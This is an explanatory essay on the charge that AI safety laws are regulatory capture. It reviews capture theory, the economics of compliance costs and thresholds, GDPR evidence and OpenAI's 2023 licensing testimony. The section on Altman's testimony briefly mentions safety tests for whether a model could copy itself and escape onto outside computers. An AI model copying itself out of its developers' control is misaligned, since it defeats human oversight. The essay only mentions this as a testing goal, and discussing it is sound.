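# The charge of regulatory capture against AI safety legislation

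## What regulatory capture means and what would prove it

Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Scholars developed the idea in the mid-twentieth century, largely from the history of American railroads, trucking companies and airlines. Since 2023 it has become a common accusation in debates about artificial intelligence, as governments have considered proposals to license, audit or slow the development of the most advanced models, or to make developers disclose more about that work. Some companies that build these models support some of the proposals, and their critics suspect a commercial motive.

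A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws often define it by the amount of computation used to train it. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained parameters, so others can run and modify it. An incumbent is a company already established in a market.

People who complain of regulatory capture in AI often want opposite things. In September 2026 the investor Joe Lonsdale, who has money in the AI developer Anthropic, warned that the safety rules Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were promoting could produce an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026). A month later the journalist Brian Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, accused Anthropic of trying to write its own laws. He called its draft federal bill "a bad joke" because the government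 could block a model only if a catastrophe were imminent. Lonsdale fears rules that shut out rivals, while Merchant fears rules too weak to restrain the company that drafted them. A single law could burden newcomers and also go easy on incumbents, but each complaint needs its own evidence.

The term "regulatory capture" is itself disputed. The New Republic files Timothy Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) under "Regulatory Capture"; Noah wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. The conservative columnist Timothy Carney shares the complaint in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) but rejects the term, arguing that big business had no need to capture these regulations because it created them.

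### Railroads, reformers and economists

One of the founding accounts concerned the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), which Congress created in 1887 to restrain the railroads. Samuel Huntington (1952), in *The Marasmus of the ICC*, traced the commission's political support. Farmers and commercial shippers had pushed for the law because they were angry about exorbitant and discriminatory rates, and they backed the commission against the railroads and the courts until the First World War. Their interest then faded. The commission had ended the worst abuses, the growth of cities was weakening the farm vote, and the presidents of the 1920s had little interest in restrictive regulation. An agency needs more supporters than opponents to keep its budget and powers, and the commission found new supporters in railroad management. Railroad officials were soon praising it in public, and a lawyer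 for one of the regulated interests wrote a book to show how well it did its job. Huntington used "marasmus", a medical word for wasting away, to describe the commission's decline, which he attributed to its staying with the railroads while trucks and aircraft took over more of the country's transport.

In this account, the railroads decided to live with regulation, and the commission caused much of the drift itself by seeking support. Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) generalised this drift into a life cycle with four phases: gestation, youth, maturity, when the agency loses its vitality, and old age, when it weakens and declines. Richard Posner's *The Concept of Regulatory Capture* (2014) objects that the biological metaphor is misleading because it suggests that an agency ages on its own, whereas Bernstein described a takeover by the regulated firms.

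The socialist historian Gabriel Kolko argued in *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963) that between 1900 and 1916 leading American businesses wanted federal regulation from the start and usually initiated it. He thought their problem was too little monopoly, whereas earlier historians had described Washington as intervening against monopoly. In his account, the great mergers had failed to keep out new competitors, and only the national government could provide the stability that companies had failed to arrange among themselves. Mild federal rules also protected businesses from the harsher ones that more radical local majorities were writing in the states. Kolko examined both how a law affected an industry and how its final text compared with what the industry had requested before it passed, and he gave more weight to the second.

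Writers across the political spectrum soon took up Kolko's history. The libertarian Roy Childs, in *Big Business and the Rise of American Statism*, used it against Marxist, liberal and conservative accounts. When Kolko died, the conservative Washington Examiner published an admiring tribute, *A historian who understood why big business wanted regulation*. Not all libertarians thought his history was sound support for their case. *Reconsidering Gabriel Kolko* found his evidence surprisingly weak and urged a reappraisal, though its allegation that he had doctored a quotation had to be withdrawn.

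In 1971 the economist George Stigler turned the suspicion into a general theory in *The theory of economic regulation*. The state has one resource that no private party shares, the power to coerce, and industries will try to use it. Stigler listed four things they might want: cash subsidies, control over entry by new rivals, rules that hold back substitute products or favour complementary ones, and price-fixing. The drawback of cash is that it attracts new firms, which take a share. Stigler argued that this was why existing American oil refiners preferred import quotas, which cost the country $5 billion or more a year in higher prices, to a direct payment they would have had to split with every new refinery. He concluded that any industry with enough political power will seek to control entry, and that regulation, as a rule, is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily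 for its benefit".

Voters do little to stop this, because following each issue isn't worth the effort for an individual, while the industry has a great deal at stake. Stigler allowed for exceptions, such as the heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards. Almost everyone who writes about capture now cites his article, but it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

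### From who gains to who meant it

Stigler's way of testing the theory has been as influential as the theory. In a supplementary note of 1975, he advised researchers to look at who gains and who loses from a regulation, and wrote that "the truly intended effects should be deduced from the actual effects". The Harvard scholars Daniel Carpenter and David Moss trace much of the field's bad evidence to this practice of inferring intent from effects. In their edited volume *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the main modern attempt to make the subject more rigorous, they call it a casual standard of inference that a generation of economists adopted without criticism.

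Stigler's own trucking study shows why a correlation may not prove capture. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks. Trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances, so if the railroads were behind the limits, the limits should be loosest where the average rail haul was longest. Stigler found that pattern across the states. But thinly populated states would also tend to have long rail hauls, as Carrigan and Coglianese note, drawing on Carpenter, and a heavy truck on an empty road endangers fewer people. A legislature concerned only with safety might therefore have produced the same correlation. Stigler mentions better evidence in passing. Texas and Louisiana set a payload limit of 7,000 pounds for trucks serving two or more railroad stations and 14,000 pounds for trucks serving only one, a difference that is hard to explain by safety.

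The economist Roger Noll described the general problem in 1989 as a "lurking danger of tautology". All regulation redistributes income, so every rule, good or bad, benefits somebody, and the beneficiaries very often have an organisation to represent them. An investigator who looks for winners is almost sure to find some, so finding them does not show whether a rule is captured.

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 paper by Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offers a more useful way of thinking about the winners. Yandle had joined a White House price council in 1976 expecting to teach regulators some economics, but found that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in removing them. He explained this with the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle,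 while bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Regulators were content too, since a simple closing rule is easy to administer. Yandle thought such coalitions succeed most often when the rule addresses a real public concern.

The bootlegger's profit is a reason to read the rule closely, but it isn't evidence for or against the Baptist's view of alcohol. A Sunday law that closes every saloon and does nothing about illegal sales serves the bootlegger better than the Baptist. A Baptist who noticed this could ask for a different law without changing his mind about alcohol.

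### The definition, and two directions of capture

Carpenter and Moss began their work when commentators on the left and right were blaming capture, mostly on thin evidence, for the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and then the Gulf oil spill of 2010. They define capture as the process or result by which regulation, in law or application, consistently or repeatedly moves away from the public interest and toward the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". They use "industry" partly as shorthand, accepting that a labour union or an activist group could in principle distort regulation in the same way.

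The phrase "in law or application" settles Carney's objection, at least for anyone who accepts the definition. Posner uses "capture" more narrowly, for cases where regulated firms fight an agency and win. On his usage, a statute that a legislature passes to protect those firms is not capture, which is close to what Carney says about AI. Carpenter and Moss count both cases as capture. Their definition is more practical for AI, where far more of the fighting has been over bills than over the conduct of established agencies.

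Capture can take two opposite forms. In entry-barrier capture, an industry gets rules that are stricter or more costly than the public needs, to keep out new competitors. Stigler meant this kind of capture, and Lonsdale complains of it. In corrosive capture, an industry weakens, delays or prevents rules that would benefit the public. Merchant's complaint is closer to this kind. As one example, Carpenter and Moss cite rulings by two federal banking agencies in the 1990s and early 2000s that exempted national banks and federal thrifts from state mortgage laws.

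Carpenter and Moss believe that corrosive capture, in which firms weaken regulation, has become much more common than capture that creates barriers to entry. This is partly because firms of every size can unite behind lower compliance costs, whereas an entry barrier divides the firms that gain from it from those that lose. Posner agrees that this shift has happened, but he concludes that the term "capture" is out of date because companies now mostly want to get rid of regulation and have little interest in controlling it. Carpenter and Moss prefer to keep the term and broaden its meaning.

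### How much capture is too much

Stigler's followers usually treated a finding of capture as an argument for deregulation. Carpenter and Moss think the degree of capture has to be established first. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes a regulation worse than it should be, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public is worse off than with no regulation, or the policy is so bad that it has to be replaced entirely.

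*A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, by Moss and Carpenter, sets out the arithmetic of weak and strong capture in a footnote. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, and C the damage that capture adds, either by reducing the benefits or by raising the costs. The rule's net benefit is B − K without capture and B − K − C with it. Let η be the smallest net benefit that would justify the rule, which is zero in the simplest case. Capture is weak if C is below B − K − η and strong if C exceeds it. Suppose η is zero and a rule brings benefits of 10 at a cost of 6. If capture does damage of 3, the public is still 1 ahead, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If it does damage of 5, the public is 1 behind, and repeal becomes reasonable if repair is impossible.

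Whether capture is strong or weak depends on the harm to the public, not on the industry's degree of influence. If an industry dictated an entire regulation for its own ends but the public was still better off with it than without it, the capture would be weak. A little meddling could be enough to make a barely beneficial rule do more harm than good. Moss and Carpenter expect influence and harm to go together in practice, and they suspect that strong capture is rare.

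A rule can disadvantage small firms without any capture. According to *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman, who extended Stigler's theory, observes that large companies can afford the tests the US government requires for new drugs more easily than small innovators can, even if the tests benefit patients on balance. This disadvantage counts toward K, the cost of the rule, unless someone shows that the large companies shaped the rule to produce it.

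### What an accuser has to show

Carpenter and Moss base a three-part standard on their definition. Someone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that is open to challenge, show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted in ways that plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An accuser's account of the public interest must be open to refutation. This rules out "whatever the industry opposes" and any definition so vague that every outcome satisfies it. Carpenter and Moss leave open whether to measure the public interest by the repeated choices of democratic majorities or by the methods of welfare economics, as long as the accuser commits to something others can attack. In *Corralling Capture*, the legal scholar David Engstrom writes that the accuser has to say what the regulation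 would have looked like without the industry's influence. He adds that nearly any policy can pass for public-spirited if its backers describe it the right way. Defining the public interest is harder for AI than it was for freight rates, because people who disagree about how dangerous frontier models are will also disagree about what an uncaptured rule would contain, and each side can then see the other's preferred rule as captured.

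Without such a baseline, we can't say that policy has shifted. A rule can suit an industry because the industry and the public want the same thing. Carpenter (2014), in *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, says researchers have failed to rule out this and other innocent explanations. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the spectrum to broadcasting. Stations already on the air gained from the scarcity, and the episode became a textbook example of capture. Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the historical record and found essentially no evidence of capture. Every major group, from listeners to equipment manufacturers, had supported the decision as a way to hold down costs and protect the quality of existing broadcasts, so the stations had no need to push for it.

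Accusers most often leave out the part about intent and action. An industry may benefit from a rule through bureaucratic drift, coincidence or a mistake, or because a rule that serves the public also happens to serve the industry. Showing a motive is not enough, since almost every regulated company has one. Carpenter and Moss discuss the American limits on cotton dust in textile mills. Once the large mills had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi presumed that they had come to value the standard as a barrier to newcomers. He may be right, but inertia, the difficulty of changing federal rules, or broad public support for clean air at work would also explain their silence. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the mills said to the regulator and what the regulator did about it.

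Carpenter and Moss write that capture requires firms to push regulation away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". Taken literally, this standard excludes a company that lobbies for a strict rule because it believes the public needs it, even if the company profits. Companies rarely leave written evidence of insincerity, and an executive can have both sincere and commercial motives, so the standard will miss some real capture. Carpenter and Moss acknowledge this but accept it because they think false diagnoses are far more common than missed ones.

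*Regulatory Capture Recaptured*, a review of the volume, notes that the definition makes it hard to establish capture at all. Such a high standard is politically useful because it protects existing regulation from a popular line of attack, and Philip Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* treats the book as a case study in how social science becomes "rhetorical weaponry". Engstrom finds little solid evidence in the research literature that the classic kind of capture exists. Diffuse interests often do well in politics, and concentrated ones sometimes lose badly. He allows, though, that researchers may have been looking in the wrong place. He would worry more about capture in decisions about whether to bring a particular enforcement case, because they are less public than formal rulemaking.

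### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Carpenter and Moss consider the Civil Aeronautics Board the American case that comes closest to meeting the whole standard. The board was the federal agency that controlled airline routes and fares from 1938 until its abolition. It remains a popular precedent. Erick Erickson's column *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026) cites it as an agency that the airlines took over and that never approved a new trunk carrier, meaning a major long-distance airline, in 40 years.

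For airlines, it is easy to give an account of the public interest that others can dispute. One might say that travellers do best with the fares and routes that competing airlines would offer, unless open entry makes flying less safe or leaves smaller places without service. A defender of the board could argue that one of these exceptions applied, and evidence could show whether that was right.

The departure from that baseline is also fairly clear. Stigler reported in 1971 that the board had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation. It is hard to believe that no applicant in more than thirty years would have been good for passengers, and the established carriers were the obvious beneficiaries. It is less clear whether the board ever shifted. If Congress set it up to shelter the existing airlines, the protection was there from the start, and we would have to ask who influenced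 the statute.

There is less evidence of intent and action than the board's reputation suggests. Critics made the charge openly at Senate hearings in 1975. Donald Baker, a senior antitrust official in the Justice Department, blamed the board's wide discretion and testified that agencies had generally used such discretion to favour the companies they were supposed to regulate. This generalisation does not identify an airline that asked for a decision against the public interest and got it. Yandle mentions that by 1983 some airline executives wanted the old uniform pricing back, which is good evidence of a motive but does not show how the policy came about. Carpenter and Moss conclude that even here proof that the industry caused the policy "remains elusive".

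The United States deregulated airlines, trucking and other industries in the late 1970s, which is also awkward for the simplest version of capture theory. Carrigan and Coglianese note that this was hard to reconcile with Stigler's picture of regulation as a barrier that incumbents obtain and keep. Yandle attributed the change to rising energy prices, population shifts and new aircraft, and he also credited reformers inside government, including the economist Alfred Kahn at the Civil Aeronautics Board.

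### Bills that are not yet law

Capture is much harder to prove for a bill than for an agency with four decades of decisions behind it, and even for the agency the proof is incomplete. Carpenter and Moss define capture by what regulation consistently or repeatedly does, but no agency has yet enforced a bill or neglected to, and no competitor has stayed out of the market because of it.

Before a bill passes, lobbying records and public statements can show what companies asked for, and a comparison of drafts can show whether the text changed to suit them. Estimates of compliance costs suggest who would bear the burden. This evidence may establish that companies tried to influence the bill, sometimes what they intended, and occasionally that the wording shifted. It cannot establish how the law will affect the public, which distinguishes weak capture from strong capture or from none. Legislators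 may amend the bill, courts may narrow it, and an agency may apply it in unexpected ways. The charge becomes easier to test once the bill passes, because the statute itself can contain the industry's terms, but its effects still take time to appear.

Critics can still legitimately oppose a bill because they expect it to lead to capture. Lawmakers have to act on forecasts, and Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that practical judgments almost always rest on inconclusive data. But the charge is then a forecast, and its strength depends on how precisely the critic can explain which provision will help which companies, and how.

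The most famous document in the history of capture is a forecast. In December 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who would soon become attorney general, advised a railroad president named Charles Perkins against seeking repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the popular demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and that as it got older it would increasingly see things as the railroads did. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome expected capture, though writers have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the first national regulators. According to Huntington's chronology, the railroads kept opposing the commission for years afterwards, Congress gave it the power to cap their rates in 1906, and the commission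 turned to the railroads for support only after the First World War. By that account, Olney's letter would have been wrong as a description of the commission's loyalties for most of the next three decades.

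## How a safety rule can protect large AI companies from competitors

Critics who expect safety laws to entrench the largest AI companies usually begin with the cost of compliance. Writing a safety policy, hiring a compliance officer and paying an outside auditor are fixed costs, meaning they are much the same whether a developer has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A large company can spread these costs over more sales, so an expense that is minor for it may put a small competitor out of business.

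An essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this to AI, arguing that incumbents can profit by raising their rivals' costs even when the safety advocates on the same side are sincere. Incumbents are also already organised politically, whereas companies that don't exist yet have no lobbyists. The essay argues that competition gives incumbents a motive, because since 2023 quality-adjusted prices for generative models have fallen by about 80% and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson argues more broadly in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that laws written for a particular technology tend to entrench incumbents, and would rather leave AI to long-standing rules on fraud, negligence and contract.

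### A worked example

Suppose every AI developer has to spend $2 million a year on compliance, and each earns 20 cents of profit per dollar of revenue before that expense. All the figures in this example are hypothetical.

| Hypothetical firm | Yearly revenue | Profit before compliance | Compliance cost, no threshold | Compliance cost, exemption below $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10 million | $2 million | $2 million (20% of revenue) | None |
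| Close to the line | $499 million | $99.8 million | $2 million (0.4%) | None |
| Large | $5 billion | $1 billion | $2 million (0.04%) | $2 million (0.04%) |

With no threshold, the small firm spends 500 times as large a share of its revenue on compliance as the large firm does, which wipes out the small firm's profit. If the small firm closes and its customers move to the large firm, the large firm gains $10 million in sales and $2 million in profit, enough to cover its own compliance cost. A large company could therefore support this rule for purely commercial reasons.

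An exemption below $500 million reverses the advantage, because the large firm carries a cost that its small competitor doesn't. Anyone who argues that this version of the rule shuts out start-ups has to identify another mechanism.

The firm with $499 million in revenue can lose money by growing. If its revenue rises to $501 million, it earns another $400,000 but must spend $2 million on compliance, leaving it $1.6 million worse off. It comes out ahead only once its revenue passes $509 million. A company that doubles its revenue every year would get there in about ten days, so no sensible manager would hold back growth to avoid the expense. But if compliance cost $50 million, the firm would need more than $749 million in revenue to come out ahead, which would take the same fast-growing company about seven months and a slower one many years. Some firms in that position would stay below the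 threshold or sell themselves to a company already above it.

A threshold protects entrants while they are small, but it deters firms from growing past it when the added cost of compliance is large compared with the profit they can expect from doing so. Lawmakers can reduce the sudden increase in cost by phasing duties in over a year or two, or by starting with light duties and adding heavier ones at higher thresholds.

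### What the threshold measures

Revenue is a poor measure of who can build a dangerous model. If a rule covered only companies above a certain revenue, a new company with no sales and a billion dollars from investors could train one and remain exempt. Legislators have therefore often based thresholds on the amount of computation used in training or its cost, sometimes together with revenue.

Chips get cheaper, so a fixed computation threshold that covers only the leading companies this year will cover smaller ones later. The law firm Quinn Emanuel complains that some models exceed the European AI Act's computation threshold, or may soon, although they are much smaller than the best-known ones, and that the added compliance costs make them less competitive. According to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*, the Chamber of Progress, a technology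 industry group, has warned that a test based on computing costs could catch harmless systems and miss small models that pose real risks.

How a law counts computation also matters, as *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) points out. Suppose a start-up takes an open-weight model just above the legal threshold and trains it a little further, adding 1% to the computation. If the law attributes the total to the start-up, the start-up becomes a frontier developer after doing only about 1% of the computation itself. California's SB 53 includes fine-tuning and other modifications in a model's total, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025), so it matters in practice which developer the total is attributed to.

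### Compliance beside the cost of a frontier model

Share of revenue is a natural measure of compliance costs for an ordinary business, but a company trying to reach the frontier may spend heavily while earning little. Comparing that company's compliance costs with the cost of its model makes more sense.

*SB 53 FAQs*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an expert estimate that a training run at the law's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars, more than an early-stage start-up can pay. If such a run cost $80 million, the $2 million compliance cost from the worked example would add 2.5%.

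Published estimates are mostly lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) estimated that the strictest duties then under discussion in Europe would cost 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with 10^24 to 10^26 operations. The Future Society used the result to argue for stricter binding rules, so its estimate deserves the same caution as one from an industry lobby.

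*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) examines the US Commerce Department's estimate of the burden of a proposed rule that would have required frontier developers to report to it every quarter. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours of work a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At the $101 an hour that Rinehart cites for lawyers, that is about $34,000 per company. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that the estimate was far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart is rightly sceptical of all such numbers. Government auditors who reviewed 200 official paperwork estimates in 2018 found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

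Even the highest of these figures for the reporting rule is about 1% of an $80 million training run. The chips, data and staff are a much greater barrier than the paperwork. The fixed-cost argument is therefore weak against a disclosure rule that covers only frontier developers, unless the true cost is many times what even the critics have suggested. It is much stronger against a rule that also covers companies far from the frontier, or one whose main burden isn't paperwork.

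### Waiting for permission

A licence requires a company to get approval before it acts, and the wait can cost more than the application. If an entrant spends $5 million a month on staff and computers and approval takes six months, the delay costs it $30 million, fifteen times the yearly compliance cost in the worked example. An incumbent also has to wait, but it can keep selling its previous model. The entrant may have nothing else to sell, and its model may be out of date by the time it is approved.

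Licensing also gives the regulator discretion, because it must decide whether a model is safe enough and frontier models have no settled standard comparable to a crash test. A company that deals with officials every month will learn what the regulator expects sooner than a newcomer will. The regulator can also refuse to license new companies. The Civil Aeronautics Board kept out new trunk airlines this way for decades, and an estimate of compliance costs would have missed that barrier.

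*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, presented licences for deploying frontier models, and possibly for developing them, as one way to enforce safety standards. It also warned against both overregulation and moving too slowly, and called the balance difficult. The case for a licence is that it can stop a dangerous model before release, which a fine afterwards can't do. This benefit doesn't depend on who gains commercially, but waiting for a licence still costs a new entrant money.

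### Rules modelled on a leader's own practice

A law can also require every company to do what the leading ones already do. If a company has a safety team, a published policy for handling dangerous capabilities and a contract with outside testers, a law that requires all three adds little to its costs. A competitor without them has to start from scratch, and the law may require them in a form that suits the leader's products better than the competitor's.

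The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among American states and other governments on requiring frontier developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Leading developers had already published such documents voluntarily. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* describes the general danger as "well-meaning guardrails that double as moats," which arise when lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the companies they mean to regulate and those companies help write the rules.

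A safety rule may match a leading company's existing practice for an innocent reason. A legislator who wants a rule that companies can follow will naturally start with what some of them already do. The rule also binds the leader, which can no longer drop the practice when money is short or a competitor catches up. Better evidence of a commercial motive would be a requirement that matches the leader's practice, does little for safety and costs other companies a lot, such as a particular document format or a testing method that only one company uses.

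A law that copies the leading company's safety practice can also be too weak. If that practice was inadequate, the law protects the company from having to improve it. That would be corrosive capture, and small competitors might not object to it.

### Why open-weight developers are different

A company that runs its model on its own servers can still watch for misuse, close accounts, add safeguards or withdraw the model after release. If it publishes the weights instead, it gives up most of these powers. Other people can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and train it for new purposes, and the developer may never find out.

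Anderljung and colleagues proposed standards under which developers would keep monitoring what a released model can do, repeat the risk assessment when important information emerges, and update the safeguards. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can do all three. An open-weight developer can reassess its model but cannot make anyone install an update. If the law makes the duty to update absolute, it amounts to a ban on publishing the weights of any model it covers.

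A rule that restricted the release of model weights would benefit closed developers, because a free model that customers can run themselves limits what closed developers can charge. It would also hurt the many small companies that build products on open weights because they can't afford to train a large model. They would lose a cheap input even if the law exempted them. But the rule wouldn't always favor large companies over small ones, since Meta, one of the world's largest technology companies, published the weights of its Llama models, and many small developers keep theirs private.

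The same facts support the safety case for treating open models differently. Anderljung and colleagues' main reasons for regulating frontier models include rapid proliferation, which lets people get around safeguards. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, being unable to recall it is a serious problem no matter who profits from the restriction. We therefore can't tell from an unequal burden on open-weight developers whether lawmakers were protecting the public or the closed companies.

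One test is whether the law could get most of the safety benefit from duties that an open-weight developer can perform. Before release, the developer can test whether outsiders could easily strip the safeguards or train the model to do something dangerous. Lawmakers can also limit the developer's responsibility for what others do later. Teichmann (2026), writing about the European AI Act, argues for dividing duties among those who train, modify and deploy a model according to factors such as control and foreseeability. If open-weight developers have proposed a workable division of this kind, a law that omits it deserves more suspicion than one that attempts it.

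### Evidence from European privacy law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, is the best-studied recent test of whether a technology rule favours large companies. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It gives people rights over their personal data, requires companies to protect and document that data, and allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Researchers have studied the law's effects, so their findings can show whether the economic mechanism works but not whether any company intended it.

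In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the outside vendors that websites use for advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. They scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, appearing each time to be a user in France, and recorded which vendors' systems the browser contacted. One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, so concentration among vendors rose by 17%, mainly to the benefit of Google and Facebook.

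By the end of 2018 both changes had disappeared overall. Only the advertising category, which regulators watched most closely, was still more concentrated than before, by 6.3%. The rebound is hard to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting effect. Regulators also fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, and websites may have stopped worrying. Johnson and colleagues trust the short-run result most because they had only one scan from before the deadline and no suitable control group. In *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and also found that concentration rose.

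Websites' choice of vendors drove this change, rather than the vendors' compliance costs. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a site trying to limit its legal risk may prefer a large vendor because it has a better product or seems more likely to comply. This mechanism is separate from the fixed cost of compliance, and exempting small vendors would not necessarily stop it.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, by Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), is closer to the fixed-cost argument. In their model, developers launch an app if they expect its revenue to exceed the cost of development. The GDPR there raises the cost and lowers the revenue, so some apps are no longer worth launching. They tracked 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new launches fell by 47%. In their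 survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs.

The apps that vanished had few users, so consumers may hardly have missed them. The apps that were never launched matter more, because developers are bad at predicting which apps will succeed. The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40%, nearly as much as the total number of new apps.

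Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *Response*, identify a serious problem with the figure of one third. Google was clearing old and low-quality apps out of its store in 2018. More than 116,000 disappeared on a single day in March, well before the law applied, and Apple's store had no comparable drop. They conclude that the study probably overestimates the exits caused by the GDPR. Their objection has less force against the result on new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also roughly halved on Apple's store, which Google's purge can't explain. However, entry had started to fall before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, but without an unaffected group of apps it is hard to rule out a general slowdown.

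Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, made a better comparison, using records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with similar American firms before and after the GDPR. Two years after the law took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data than if they had followed the American trend. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the GDPR raised the cost of using data by 22% on average, and by less for larger firms. But data is a small part of most firms' costs, so total variable production costs rose by only 0.08% in manufacturing and 0.62% in software. These figures leave out multinationals. They also cover only variable costs, which rise and fall with how much a firm produces, and exclude fixed costs.

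Surveys put the cost of complying with the GDPR at $1.7 million for small and medium-sized businesses and $70 million for large ones. Large firms paid about 40 times as much, so the cost was not strictly fixed. But many large firms would be more than 40 times as big, and those firms still paid less relative to their size.

*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023) reviews the wider literature and reports that many studies found greater harm to smaller firms. One found that the number of venture investments in EU technology companies fell by 26%, with early-stage companies among the worst affected. The evidence on innovation is more mixed. Overall, the GDPR probably burdened small firms more, although the size and duration of the effect are uncertain.

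### What carries over to AI

The GDPR's reach is the strongest reason not to apply these results directly to AI safety laws. It covered firms of any size and affected more than 20 million of them, as a presentation by Jiménez Hernández notes. A law that covers a handful of frontier developers would not apply to the AI equivalent of a small app developer. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which companies used to make money, whereas a duty to publish a safety policy doesn't take away an input.

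A hospital or bank choosing an AI model may worry about being blamed for what the model does. If a law makes such customers more anxious, they may choose a famous supplier even when the law exempts smaller ones, or demand the same documents from both. If they demand the same documents, exempt suppliers would have to comply anyway to win their business. GDPR research on how websites choose advertising vendors makes this plausible, but AI customers may behave differently.

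Uncertainty about enforcement can also favor large AI companies. Companies respond to what they think a regulator will do, which is hardest to predict when a rule is new. A small AI developer with one lawyer could withdraw a product over an unclear rule that a large company would test.

### When regulation helps an entrant

Customers often choose a well-known company because they can't judge an unfamiliar one. A start-up may have a safer model than the market leader but no convincing way to prove it, since every supplier says its product is safe. A credible outside audit gives customers something to rely on besides the company's name. R Street's essay opposes most AI safety legislation, but it predicts that private assurance firms will provide trustworthy signals of a model's safety and quality. A public standard could also provide such signals, and it would spare the start-up from satisfying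 a different questionnaire for each large customer.

Clear rules can also reduce legal costs. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, EU officials say that companies following the European code of practice for general-purpose models will get greater legal certainty and perhaps lower administrative costs. This is a prediction by those responsible for the policy rather than a measured result. The GDPR is a discouraging precedent, since in its first weeks websites shifted towards vendors they already knew.

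Whether an audit helps an entrant depends partly on the audit's price. The small firm in the worked example would need $10 million in new sales, double its present revenue, to pay for a $2 million audit, but only $1 million to pay for a $200,000 one. An exemption may also leave the firm without a certificate that its larger competitors can show to customers. Lawmakers could avoid this by letting exempt developers volunteer for a cheaper audit suited to smaller models. A start-up could then wait to buy one until a customer's order would cover the cost.

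## OpenAI's licensing proposal of 2023

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told a US Senate subcommittee that companies like his should need a government licence for their most powerful AI models. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT less than six months earlier and was probably the best-known AI developer. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said he couldn't recall large companies ever coming before the senators to "plead with us to regulate them". Critics soon suggested that OpenAI wanted licensing because it would help the company keep its lead.

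### What Altman asked for

Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three rules in plain English. Altman proposed three, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Congress would create an agency that licensed "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, for example on whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

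Critics mostly attacked Altman's spoken testimony, but his written statement was milder. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold, along with incentives to comply. Registration would inform the government that a model exists but, unlike licensing, would not let the government stop it. Altman also wanted a broad range of experts and organisations to write the safety standards and keep them up to date.

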